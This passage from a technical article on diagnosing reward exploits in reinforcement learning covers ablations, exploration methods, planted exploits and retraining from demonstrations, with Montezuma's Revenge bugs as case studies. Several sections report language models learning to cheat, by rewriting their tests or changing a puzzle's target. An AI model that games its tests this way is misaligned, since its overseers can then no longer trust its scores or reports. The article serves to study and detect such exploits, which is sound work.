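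The designer can measure the incentive to exploit by planning twice, once freely and once with the exploit blocked, for instance by ending the episode without reward as soon as the detector fires. In variant A, blocking the exploit lowers the best return from 11.97 to 8.57, so the exploit adds 3.40. In variant B, the best return is 8.57 either way. This method also covers variants of the exploit, because the planner considers all of them. The designer still has to check that the best remaining behaviour is the intended one and not a different exploit.

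*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, shows how easy it is to misjudge a reward without this calculation. Students edit a gridworld with a goal eight steps away and a pit four steps away. When they change the pit's reward to +5, the agent learns to end up in the pit because it hasn't explored enough. This looks like a typical exploit, but value iteration gives a best return of 6.38, for going to the goal, while the pit is worth only about 4.0.

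The pit becomes the better choice only once its reward exceeds 7.774. The numbers fit a goal reward of 10 and a penalty of 0.1 for every earlier step, with γ = 0.95:

Goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38

Pit: 5 × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 4.00

An ablation that ended with agents in the pit would have cast suspicion on a reward that favoured the goal by a wide margin.

Planning isn't possible in most large environments because nobody can list their states. But the designer may be able to build a small version that keeps the features the exploit depends on. The result applies to the original only to the extent that the two match in those features, the rewards and the number of steps.

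### Logging each part of the reward

All of this is much easier if the training code records R and F separately, but often it doesn't. Knox and colleagues examined eight papers on autonomous driving that used shaping, and none described which part of the reward was shaping. They recommend defining the task and shaping rewards separately and reporting the return for each.

Plotting both returns over training can already give a hint. If an agent in variant B first learns the dock and then moves to the counter, its return under R + F rises from 8.57 to 10.00 while its return under R falls to 5.99. In variant A, both returns rise.

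A high shaped return with little success at the task is a weaker sign. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses it as an automatic warning when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20 per cent. The paper calls this a heuristic and reports false alarms. The warning also can't distinguish the two variants, since in both the agent has a high shaped return and never docks.

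The logs should record both the reward the designer wrote and the reward the learner received. Some algorithms clip every reward to between −1 and 1. Knox lists this as a trap, because a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision would then count no more than a reward of 1 for arriving. Clipping would cut the dock's reward from 10 to 1 and its return to 0.86. The counter's rewards are small enough to stay unchanged, so the agent would have an incentive to go to the counter even in variant B without F.

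The learner can also estimate future returns for each part of the reward. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train one value function per reward component and add them up to choose actions:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Qᵢ is the expected return from component i and wᵢ is its weight. MacGlashan and colleagues also measure each component's influence, which is how much the agent's preferred action would shift if that component were missing. A component can be large but have no influence if the agent gets it whatever it does. In a simulated moon landing, the shaping terms for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout training, which they took as a possible sign that the agent relied too much on those terms.

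For an exploit, this can show where along the trajectory F is steering the agent. But the estimates assume that the agent keeps following its current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the estimates don't show what would happen if someone changed the weights and retrained the agent. In the loop example, the value of R at the start would be 7.94, because the trained agent takes the loop, and the decomposition wouldn't show that the agent could get 11.97 without it.

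The estimates can also be wrong. In the moon landing, the predicted return from the crash penalty was sometimes positive, although a penalty can never add reward. The designer should therefore compare two behaviours by adding up their recorded rewards, and use the learned values only to decide where to look.

### When the comparison breaks down

Sometimes the designer has no intended trajectory to compare with the exploit. They may be able to make one by writing a simple policy by hand, as Osei did for the cleaning robot, recording a human, or editing the exploit. If not, an estimate of the intended behaviour's return may be enough. In the NetHack task of finding the Oracle, the hallucinated Oracle and the real one earned the same base reward, so under discounting, the behaviour that reaches its Oracle sooner and more reliably has the higher return. The designer would only need to estimate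 how many turns the real descent takes and how often the agent would survive it. A poor human demonstration can be worse than such an estimate, because the exploit may outscore it just by being quicker.

In other cases the returns are too close to tell which policy scores higher. Osei's two hand-written policies differed by only 0.1 in their final sensor scores. The exploiting policy got the maximum every time, and the honest one had a standard deviation of 0.4, so over the 20 layouts the interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. Testing more layouts would narrow it. Discounting favours the rugs in this case, though, so the designer should compare discounted returns before concluding that the two are equal. If they are, R gives the agent no reason to choose either behaviour, and it will probably learn whichever is easier to find. A reward like that needs repair even though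 it doesn't favour the exploit.

Rewards that depend on history are awkward to recompute. In the moon-landing simulator, the landing reward arrives many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations stay the same in the meantime. MacGlashan and colleagues noticed this because the agent's predictions for that reward went flat, and they added a measure of the time since the craft had stopped moving. Someone relabelling the original observations one step at a time couldn't tell when the reward was due. Saving the simulator's internal state or logging R as the agent receives it avoids this problem. History also limits how one can edit a trajectory. If R gives a reward for an item only the first time, a segment copied from later in the episode may earn a reward that it wouldn't have earned in its original place.

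R may also be a learned model, for example one trained on human preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes reward hacking as the case where such a model gives some state and action a much higher reward than the true objective would. Exploits often lead to states that were rare or absent in the model's training data, where its output may be close to arbitrary. The comparison still shows which behaviour this model scores higher, as long as the designer uses the version that trained the agent. But the score could change a lot if the trajectory were slightly different or the model were retrained on the same data. The designer can test the effect of retraining by training several reward models with different seeds and scoring both the exploit and the intended behaviour under each. If every model scores the exploit higher, the data or the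 training method probably caused the error. If only one does, the error is more likely specific to that model, and an agent trained on another might have had no incentive to learn the exploit.

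## Retraining with stronger exploration

Scoring a recorded exploit under the base reward R tests that exploit and its close variants, but R may also favour exploits that no agent has found. The designer can look for those by repeating the ablation with a learner that explores more thoroughly. The designer should also rerun the shaped agent with the same exploration method, so that the two sets of runs still differ only in the shaping term F.

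Much of the evidence comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in rooms full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player can need hundreds of steps to get from one reward to the next.

### Novelty bonuses

A common way to make an agent explore is to pay it for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent trains on R plus a novelty bonus. If the designer can count the visits n(s) to each state, a standard choice is

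bonus(s) = β/√n(s)

where β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns β and the hundredth earns a tenth of that. In the dock-and-counter task, every new state on the way to the counter would earn a bonus, so the agent would no longer have to guess all ten actions at once.

Plain counts are useless when the state is a screen image, because almost every image is new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. They fitted a probability model to the screens seen so far and noted the probability ρ of a screen before the model learned from it, and the probability ρ′ afterwards. With real counts, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving for N gives

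N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting raises a screen's probability from 1 per cent to 1.98 per cent, its pseudo-count is 1. An agent given a bonus based on pseudo-counts learned to get through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames. Most previously published agents had average scores close to zero.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second is trained to predict those numbers on the screens the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared prediction error, which is small for familiar screens and large for new ones. Agents trained on this bonus alone, with no game score, still found more than half of the 24 rooms. The best agent trained on both the bonus and the score often found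 22.

Burda and colleagues let the novelty return continue past a "game over", because dying doesn't stop the agent from discovering things in the next game. They didn't do the same for the game's score, because an agent could then repeatedly collect an early reward by dying on purpose and starting again. If a designer running an ablation let the score's return continue too, the agent would have an incentive for an exploit that the original training didn't have.

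### Going back to earlier states

Novelty bonuses can still leave large areas unexplored. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) suggest two reasons in *Go-Explore*. The first is detachment. An agent that has explored half of one maze may wander into another. By the time it finishes there, it has used up the bonuses along the path to the first maze and forgotten the way, so it has no incentive to return. The second is derailment, in which an agent knows the way to a promising state but its random exploration keeps taking it off course. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, an ε-greedy agent completes a known 10-step route 46 per cent of the time, but a 100-step route only about once in 2,400 attempts.

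Their algorithm avoids both problems by keeping an archive of states and returning to them directly:

1. Choose a state from the archive, favouring those that the search has rarely chosen or visited.
2. Restore the simulator to that state.
3. Take random actions for 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time.
4. Add any new states to the archive. If the search reached a known state with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, save the better route.

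To keep the archive manageable, Ecoffet and colleagues shrank each screen to an 11 × 8 greyscale image and treated screens that then looked identical as one state.

In the dock-and-counter task, the archive would never hold more than about 15 states. Each time the algorithm picked one at random and tried a single random action, it would have at least a 1 in 60 chance of extending the route to the counter. So it would need at most about 600 tries on average to reach the counter, compared with 10.5 million episodes for the ε-greedy agent.

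The search adds nothing to R and doesn't need a neural network, but it needs a simulator that can restore a saved state. It produces only recordings, so Ecoffet and colleagues then used them to train an agent on the game's score.

### Tree search without a policy

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, also explore without training an agent. They argue that training is an inefficient way to explore because the novelty bonuses keep changing and the agent has to keep relearning. Their algorithm runs many copies of the game in parallel, in four groups of 32 for Atari games:

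1. Each copy picks a random action and mostly repeats it for between 3 and 20 steps, stopping early if it earns a reward.
2. Any copy that has lost a life counts as dead. The others save their state.
3. The winner is the surviving copy with the most reward so far. If several are tied, the one with the most novel screen wins, as measured by random network distillation.
4. Dead copies restart from the winner's state. If every copy has died, each goes back to an earlier point on its own path.
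5. After several rounds, every copy in a group moves to the winner's state. A group whose best reward is below the overall best moves to the overall winner's state.

The search uses novelty to choose where to go next, but no agent receives it as a reward. When Mhammedi and Cohan picked the winners at random instead, the search didn't get past the first level.

Ranking by reward first is a good way to reach high scores, but it can steer the search away from an exploit. In the dock-and-counter task, a copy at the dock has earned 10, while a copy halfway to the counter has earned nothing. If the episode continues after docking, the algorithm will pull every copy to the dock. A designer looking for exploits could count docking as a death, which would send the search elsewhere. Go-Explore doesn't need this adjustment, because every state in its archive always has some chance of being selected.

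On Montezuma's Revenge, the search used 400 million frames per run, while training the final agents took 15 to 20 billion. A designer could therefore run the search first, apply the exploit detector to the recordings, use R to score anything it finds, and train an agent only if the answer is still unclear. If the environment is random, though, the best of many recordings may have scored well by luck, and the designer would have to train a policy to measure what the exploit earns on average.

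### When the bonus creates an exploit

Novelty bonuses are shaping terms too, so a designer who deletes F and adds a bonus has replaced one possible cause of exploits with another. Suppose the counter in variant B has a display of random digits, so that every step there looks new. Under R, the counter is worth 5.99 and the dock 8.57. A bonus of 0.22 per step that never faded would be enough to make the counter worth more than the dock, and the designer would wrongly blame R for the exploit.

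Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that can't stop watching TV static. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real case known as "dancing with skulls", in which agents playing Montezuma's Revenge with random network distillation seek out danger. Random network distillation should be less prone to the problem than most methods, because the screen fully determines the numbers it predicts. But Mhammedi and Cohan note that it can still treat random observations as new for a long time.

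One response is to make the bonus potential-based. In the method from *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the agent receives bonuses throughout the episode, and all of them are subtracted at the last step. Because of discounting, the amount subtracted has to be larger than the original bonus. With γ = 0.99, it has to be about 23,000 times larger for a bonus received 1,000 steps earlier. Forbes and colleagues found that agents trained this way never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge. Subtracting each bonus after one step worked better, but not as well as the ordinary bonus. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) instead proposes a potential based on the errors of a prediction model that stays fixed within each episode.

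Forbes and colleagues developed a method that corrects the bonus only where it would change which actions the agent prefers under R. Their best version scored higher than the ordinary bonus. However, the method could cause problems in an ablation because it relies on the agent's current estimates of the return under R. An agent that has never reached the counter will probably underestimate the return from the first step towards it, so the method may cut the bonus for the step that leads to the exploit. The best version phases the correction in gradually, which at least does not affect the early search.

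A simpler response is to use the bonus only during the search and train the final agent on R alone. Forbes and colleagues tested a method that reduces the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Scores dropped rapidly as the bonus ran out and never recovered, so when an exploit disappears along with the bonus, the agent may just have forgotten how to do it. The log can help show whether this happened, because an agent that leaves the counter for the dock has found something that gets more reward under R, while one that stops reaching either has lost its skills.

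Keeping the recordings from the search and using them to train a new agent on R is safer, as Ecoffet and colleagues and Mhammedi and Cohan did. Mhammedi and Cohan even added a reward to some of their searches. In tasks with a simulated robot hand, a copy earned 1 the first time it touched the door handle, hammer or ball. They then trained the final agents on the original rewards only, so the extra reward affected which recordings the agents learned from but not what they were rewarded for.

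### Letting the shaped agent collect the data

The agent trained with F can already reach the exploit, so it can also guide the search. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) trains two agents on the same games, a main agent that learns only from R and an auxiliary agent that learns from a shaped reward. The auxiliary agent chooses 95 per cent of the actions at first, and its share later falls steadily to zero. Because the main agent learns partly from actions it didn't choose, the algorithm corrects for the difference by importance sampling and limits the size of the resulting updates.

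This lets F lead the main agent to the exploit without rewarding it for going there. In variant A, the main agent should keep going to the counter once it plays alone. In variant B, it should switch to the dock, provided it has also seen the dock during training.

Huang and Ontañón tested the method on three tasks in a simplified strategy game, with ten seeds each. The table gives the average return under R.

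| Training | Attack the enemy | Build combat units | Defeat a random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R alone | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Action guidance, short handover | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Action guidance, long handover | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

An ordinary ablation of the second task would have been uninformative, because agents trained on R alone built almost no units. With action guidance, agents that had never received the shaped reward did about as well as those trained on it, at least with the short handover. (Both versions in the table skip updates from games without any reward. Huang and Ontañón added this because too many such updates seemed to make the main agent settle too early, but it helped in some cases and did harm in others.)

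A long handover can also pass on habits learned from the shaped reward. In the second task, agents trained on the shaped reward gathered every available resource before building their first unit, probably because gathering also earned them rewards. Main agents with the long handover picked up this habit, although R rewarded only building units. Those with the short handover built and gathered at the same time. An exploit could persist in the same way, so the designer should let the main agent play alone for a long time and see whether the exploit fades. Huang and Ontañón also tried a version in which the auxiliary agent permanently keeps choosing half of the actions. It scored well, but it wouldn't work as an ablation, because F would still influence the final behaviour.

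### Replacing the shaping term with a potential-based one

Instead of deleting F, the designer can replace it with a potential-based version, which keeps the guidance and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the dock-and-counter task, let the potential be 0.5k after k correct actions towards the counter, and zero on the dock route and after a wrong action. With γ = 0.95, the next correct action earns

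0.95 × 0.5(k + 1) − 0.5k = 0.475 − 0.025k

The bonus falls from 0.475 for the first action to 0.25 for the tenth, so the agent still gets feedback at every step. Once the agent is at the counter, the potential stays at 5, and each further step brings a penalty of 5 − 0.95 × 5 = 0.25. After discounting, the bonuses on the way and the penalties at the counter each total 2.99, so they cancel. The counter is therefore worth 11.97 in variant A and 5.99 in variant B, the same as under R alone. The new term leads the agent to the counter in both variants, but the agent has a reason to stay only in A.

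Osei chose this kind of shaping for the cleaning robot so that F would not be a second source of error. The robot's use of the rugs therefore suggests that the error is in the sensor reward.

If the exploit doesn't appear, the result is harder to interpret, because a potential-based term can fail to guide the agent. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that its effect depends on the agent's initial estimates. Suppose that every estimate starts at Q₀. When a Q-learning agent first tries an action that doesn't end the episode, its estimate rises only if the total reward for that step is greater than

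(1 − γ)Q₀

With γ = 0.95 and initial action values of Q₀ = 0, any positive bonus is enough to raise an action's value above those of untried actions. With Q₀ = 10, the bonus must exceed 0.5, and every bonus on the counter route is smaller than that. The estimated value of each correct action would then fall below 10, and the agent would turn to actions it hadn't tried.

Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this on a 25 × 25 grid. As the potential they used the true value of each state, which should be the best possible guide. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 still hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. A designer can correct the mismatch by adding the same constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. The constant is

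b/(γ − 1), where b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

and r is the usual reward for a step. This adds b to every reward except the last one in an episode.

The exception for final states, which also applies wherever a time limit ends an episode, can itself cause problems. When each step gave a reward of -1, the correction required large negative potentials, so ending an episode anywhere gave the agent a large bonus. Some agents kept returning to the place where a time limit had once ended an episode and never learned to reach the goal.

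Long routes can also weaken the guidance. On the counter route, the bonus shrinks by 0.025 with each action, so on a longer route, the twentieth correct action would earn no bonus and later ones would reduce the agent's reward. Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially to prevent this. A designer can test for such problems beforehand by computing the shaping reward along a recorded exploit and checking that it stays above the threshold.

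In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) think that preserving the optimal policies is the wrong aim, since methods that do so often perform worse than training on the shaping term F alone. Their alternative, HEPO, trains one agent on F and another on R + F, and requires the second to earn at least as much under R as the first. If the second agent falls behind, the algorithm gives R more weight. They report that HEPO outperforms standard training when the rewards are well designed, and performs well even when non-experts write them.

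HEPO can't replace the ablation, though, because its final agent still trains on F. In variant B, the agent trained on F alone goes to the counter and earns 5.99 under R. The final agent can do the same and meet the requirement exactly. Under R + F, the counter earns 10.00 and the dock only 8.57, so HEPO's objective favours the exploit even though R doesn't.

### Two bugs in Montezuma's Revenge

Research on Montezuma's Revenge provides the clearest evidence that a reward can contain exploits nobody notices until exploration improves. The base reward is the game's own score, with no shaping term, and the intended behaviour is to advance through the levels.

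Each level ends in a treasure room, where the player can collect gems before the next level starts. A little-known bug called the treasure room curse lets the player stay there: a particular sequence of actions stops the game from advancing, and new gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing for the player to collect indefinitely.

According to Ecoffet and colleagues, agents without novelty bonuses scored at most 2,500 points and never finished the first level, even after as many as 22 billion frames, so they had no chance of finding the bug. One of the best methods with novelty bonuses finished the level in 10 per cent of its runs. Go-Explore finished it in 57 of 100 runs, and in 51 of those 57 the highest-scoring recording used the bug.

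Ecoffet and colleagues kept the reward unchanged and, for each run, discarded every recording that hadn't reached the highest level found in that run. A player caught in the bug can't leave the treasure room, so a recording that reached a new level couldn't contain the bug on the previous level. Agents trained with the remaining recordings averaged 43,763 points.

In another version, Ecoffet and colleagues gave the search the player's position, room, level and keys. None of the highest-scoring recordings used the bug, and the trained agents averaged 666,474 points. Either the search never found the bug or it found ordinary play that scored more. An exploit can therefore be missing from the best recordings of a very strong search, so the designer should run the detector on every recording.

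Mhammedi and Cohan's search found another endless source of points, which they describe as previously undocumented. In the middle room of each level, where a skull rolls along a platform, a player carrying a key can jump left from the rope on the right and touch the platform. The game then takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can fetch it and repeat the jump.

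They blocked this bug during the search. Whenever a copy of the game earned points, the program compared part of the screen with stored images of the middle room and checked the last four frames for the sudden movement of a jump from the rope. If both matched, it counted the copy as dead, so the search continued from a different one. They then trained the final agents on the original score, under which the jump still earns points. To keep the treasure room bug from inflating the results, they threw out any test game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. The final agents averaged 196,312 points.

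Researchers had studied the game for at least ten years without noticing the middle room bug. Earlier agents may have used it without anyone realising, since agents with random network distillation had already visited most of the rooms and nobody was checking for this jump. But an ablation with 2015 methods would almost certainly not have revealed either bug, and the designer might have concluded that the score was sound.

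Stronger exploration also leads to behaviour that is hard to classify. Some of Mhammedi and Cohan's best agents walk back and forth between the first room and its neighbour, waiting for the key to reappear, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. Mhammedi and Cohan regard this as a feature of the game, partly because some levels can't be finished without it, but a designer who wanted the agent to explore the whole level might call it an exploit.

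### Planting a known exploit

If a stronger learner still doesn't find an exploit, the designer can plant one of similar difficulty as another positive control and check whether the learner finds it. In the dock-and-counter task, the designer could remove the real counter and put a new one at the end of a different ten-action sequence, with variant A's rewards, then train several seeds on the modified reward without F, using the same exploration method and budget as in the ablation.

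If all five seeds find the planted counter and settle there, we can be 95 per cent confident that a run has at least a 55 per cent chance of finding it. If the real exploit is equally hard to find, five runs that don't find it are at least 54 times as likely when R is sound as when R has the exploit. For the ordinary ablation, that ratio was 1.6.

Osei's cleaning robot resembles a published example. Osei planted the flaw in the sensor reward on purpose and checked that exploiting it earned more reward before training the learner that found it. A designer should make the same check, because a learner may be right to ignore a planted exploit that yields too little reward. Once the robot reaches the dirt, it can cover it with a single action, so a learner that finds this exploit may still miss one that takes ten precise actions.

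To be similarly difficult to find, the planted exploit should take as many steps as the real one, be about as likely to turn up in random play, and have no more rewards along the way. It should also look like the rest of the environment, since a novelty bonus would draw the agent to a brightly coloured new object much faster than to a bug among familiar scenery. It should go in a separate copy of the environment, because an agent that finds the planted exploit first may never look for the real one.

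If nobody knows what the real exploit might be, the designer can plant exploits at several depths, such as 5, 10 and 20 actions, and report the deepest one the learner reliably finds. In Montezuma's Revenge, the known treasure room bug can serve as the planted exploit. The best recording used the bug in 51 of 100 Go-Explore runs, so five such runs would all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. If a new method misses it in all five runs, finding no other exploits in those runs is only weak evidence that the score is sound.

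## Retraining from demonstrations of the exploit

Even a learner that explores well may miss the exploit. But the agent trained on R + F has usually performed the exploit many times, so the designer can show recordings to a new learner and then train that learner on R alone. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) divides reinforcement learning into the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads to reward and the problem of remembering it well enough to use it in similar situations. A demonstration largely solves the first problem, so what the learner does with the exploit depends more on R and less on whether the learner happens to find it.

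Scoring the recordings under R takes less compute than training and should come first. Training also shows whether the learner can improve the exploit, perform it reliably, and still choose it over its other options.

### Replay and imitation

Q-learning and similar algorithms can learn from actions that another agent took. They store past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them for updates. The designer can add recordings of the exploit to this buffer after subtracting F from the recorded rewards.

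Suppose an agent has already learned to go to the dock, and its buffer also holds one trip to the counter. With a learning rate of 1, each replay of a step at the counter in variant A changes the counter's estimated value from V to 1 + 0.95V. After 25 replays, the estimate is 14.45. Further replays pass this value back along the ten-action route, until the first step towards the counter has an estimated value of 8.65. This is higher than the dock's 8.57, so the agent switches to the counter. In variant B, the estimated value of that first step never rises above 5.99, so the agent keeps going to the dock.

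Many published methods do more than fill the buffer with demonstrations. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge* (Garmulewicz, Michalewski and Miłoś, 2018) describes methods that prevent any action from having a higher estimated value than the demonstrator's. That rule would ruin the test, because the agent would prefer the exploit whatever R was. Sampling the demonstrations more often than other steps is less of a problem, since it leaves their rewards unchanged.

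The second option is to train the agent to imitate the recorded actions and then switch to reinforcement learning on R. Imitation is fragile because one mistake can take the agent to a state that the recordings don't cover. Garmulewicz and colleagues cite an agent that was trained to copy near-perfect human games of Montezuma's Revenge, worth over 30,000 points each, but scored 575. Even an agent that copies each action correctly 90 per cent of the time would complete a 100-step exploit only about once in 38,000 episodes. The designer should therefore run the exploit detector on the trained agent before switching to R.

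Garmulewicz and colleagues don't separate the two stages. Their agent learns from the game's score and keeps imitating throughout training. In their best version, the weight on each recorded action is

max(G − V(s), 0)

where G is the return that followed in the recording and V(s) is the return the agent currently expects from that state. The agent therefore copies only where the recording did better than it expects to do itself. If G contains only base reward, this suits an ablation rather well. In variant B, an agent that knows the dock expects 8.57 at the start, the recording returned 5.99, and the first step towards the counter gets no weight. In variant A the weight is 3.40. But V(s) is too low until the agent has learned the dock, so it is still safer to switch the imitation off after a while and judge by what happens under R alone.

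### Moving the start backwards

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, don't ask the agent to copy anything. They start its episodes inside the recording:

1. Restore the simulator to a state near the end of the recording and let the agent play from there.
2. Train it on the game's score with an ordinary algorithm.
3. When at least 20 per cent of attempts match or beat what the recording scored from that point on, move the start slightly earlier.
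4. Continue until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

Random play earns the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge only about once in half a million steps. In training, the agent at first starts right in front of the key in the first room and only has to jump. Later it starts halfway up the ladder to the key, then before the skull it must jump over, and so on.

Salimans and Chen also tested a simple cliff walk of N steps, where one of two actions at each step leads to a fall. Training time grew exponentially with N under ordinary training, but only with N² when training from the recording. In the dock-and-counter task, a tabular agent needs four guesses on average to find the next correct action at each of the ten starting points, so it learns the whole route in about 40 episodes. Random play from the beginning reaches the counter only about once in a million episodes.

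When the agent learns the route, the designer still can't conclude anything about R. A wrong action on the way to the counter ends the episode, so the agent can't reach the dock from nine of the ten starting points, and it learns to go to the counter in both variants. It can choose between the counter and the dock only once it starts from the beginning, and by then it may never have seen the dock. The designer also has to give it a recording that reaches the dock, and then keep training from the beginning for a long time. The version of the algorithm that Mhammedi and Cohan used to train their final agents can handle several recordings at once.

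The 20 per cent rule can also interfere, because it compares undiscounted scores. If the recording in variant B lasts 100 steps, it scores 45 at the counter, against 10 for the dock. An agent that correctly prefers the dock under discounting would then count as failing. In Mhammedi and Cohan's version, a success rate below 20 per cent moves the start forward again, which would put the agent back on the route to the exploit. The designer should compare discounted returns, or drop the rule once the start has reached the beginning.

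Backward training can fail for reasons other than R. Salimans and Chen trained on 128 graphics processors for two weeks, and OpenAI reports that some runs on Montezuma's Revenge still didn't converge. For two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, they found no settings that worked for the full recording. The agent has to act randomly enough to keep learning, but not so randomly that it makes too many mistakes to match a long recording. If training also stalls on a similarly long recording of the intended behaviour, the method is probably at fault.

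The last option is to delete F and continue training the exploiting agent. Like the circling bicycle, this agent may hardly explore any more. Suppose that in variant B it takes the first step towards the counter with probability 0.999, chooses equally among the other three actions otherwise, and has forgotten the way to the dock. It would then find the dock about once in 192,000 episodes, so the exploit could last for the whole training budget even though reaching the dock earns more under R.

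### Reading the direction of change

A persistent exploit is therefore weak evidence against R, and a growing one is much better. A small model shows why. Suppose the agent has mastered both behaviours and chooses between them once per episode, taking the exploit with probability x. Let D be the exploit's return under R minus the return of the intended behaviour. The policy is a softmax, meaning that each option has a score and the agent picks it with a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The policy gradient then widens or narrows the gap between the two scores at a rate proportional to x(1 − x)D. A change in the gap in turn shifts x by another factor of x(1 − x), so x changes at a rate proportional to

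x²(1 − x)²D

The direction in which the exploit's share, x, changes depends only on D, but the speed depends heavily on x. The share changes about 640 times more slowly at 1 per cent or 99 per cent than at 50 per cent, so an exploit that starts at 99 per cent may seem not to change, whichever behaviour R favours.

The designer can seed the exploit and the intended behaviour together, train from several starting shares of the exploit, such as 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and check whether the share rises or falls. If it rises from all of them, R favours the exploit over the intended behaviour as this agent performs them, and if it falls from all of them, R doesn't. If it rises from high shares and falls from low ones, the agent is probably just better at whatever it has practised more, and needs more training in both.

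With more than two behaviours, the exploit's score rises whenever its return exceeds the agent's average. Suppose an agent in variant B reaches the dock in 10 per cent of episodes, the counter in 5 per cent, and nothing in the rest. Its average return is about 1.16, while the counter returns 5.99, so the exploit grows even though R favours the dock. The exploit's score starts to fall only once the average passes 5.99, which requires the agent to reach the dock in roughly 70 per cent of episodes. Growth from a small share thus shows that R rewards the exploit more than what the agent otherwise does, which earns very little if the agent mostly fails.

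Deng and colleagues saw something similar in their programming runs: when the easy problems came first, the exploit took over earlier than under many other orders. They suggest that this order bunches the hard problems together late in training, where correct solutions are rarer and compete less with the exploit.

If the exploit fades during retraining, that result also needs checking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a long run in which a language model learned to exploit its tests, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned the exploit again more robustly. Someone who stopped the run during the collapse would have seen the exploit disappear even though it was still rewarded. A decline is evidence that R doesn't favor the exploit only if the return under R holds up and the agent still tries the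 exploit occasionally.

### Varying the starting share in Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues used a similar design with arithmetic puzzles in which a model can rewrite the test. They first trained three small models on sets of 2,000 worked examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheats, and then trained all of them on the same reward. Cheating began latest in the models trained on the 5 per cent sets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cheating rate ended up at about 80 per cent whatever the share of cheats in the examples. In the other two models, it levelled off at about 19 and 40 per cent with the smallest share, and at 45 to 52 per cent with the larger ones.

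The direction was the same throughout, but the final level depended on the seeding in two of the three models, so that level is a poor measure of how strongly R favours an exploit. The share of cheats in the examples can also differ from how often the agent cheats. In the main experiment, about 1.2 per cent of the examples were cheats, but the models hardly cheated when reinforcement learning began. A designer should sample the prepared agent to find out how often it cheats at the start.

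Khalifa and colleagues also removed every cheat from the worked examples for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero for the whole run, and the model ended up solving about 78 per cent of the puzzles honestly. With the cheats left in, it had cheated in 96 per cent of its final answers. This is a very clear case of the exploration confound. A cheat would have earned full reward in either run, but someone doing an ordinary ablation on the run without cheats in its examples would have concluded that the reward was not at fault.

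Training on demonstrations doesn't always teach a model to use an exploit. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same contaminated examples and still almost never cheated. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in its earlier training may explain this. If an exploit doesn't become more common after the demonstrations, the number of attempts in the logs still matters.

The examples also influence which exploit appears. The seeded Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without any examples, left the test alone and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. A negative result from seeded training is therefore evidence about the exploit in the recordings and perhaps similar ones, but only weak evidence about others.

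### New exploits from ordinary play

Demonstrations of the intended behaviour can also lead the learner to exploits, because they take it to places it wouldn't otherwise have reached. Garmulewicz and colleagues gave their agent up to 14 recordings of expert play in Montezuma's Revenge, all confined to the first level. The agent from their median run averaged 27,052 points. But in some test games their agents passed 100,000, and one reached 804,900, by exploiting a previously unreported bug that the recordings weren't meant to teach.

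Garmulewicz and colleagues left those games out of the average. This makes sense for comparing algorithms, since a single game of 804,900 points among 100 would have raised the average to about 34,800. But a designer who is testing R should treat the excluded games as the finding and report how many there were.

Salimans and Chen's agent also went beyond its recording. It scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 for the recording, mostly by picking up more diamonds. Nearly nine minutes into the game, it took a key that had reappeared after enough time had passed, then continued by a different route from the one in the recording. Salimans and Chen hadn't known that keys could reappear.

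People then disagreed about what to call it. OpenAI's code repository describes the agent as exploiting "a flaw in the emulator", while Salimans and Chen's paper describes it as a feature of the game. Mhammedi and Cohan agree with the paper. Retraining could not settle this, because the score rewards using the key either way, and whether using it is an exploit depends on what the designer intended.

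A run seeded only with the intended behaviour is therefore worth adding to the design. If the agent in that run finds a new way of scoring, a competent agent can find it, so a deployed agent might well find it too.

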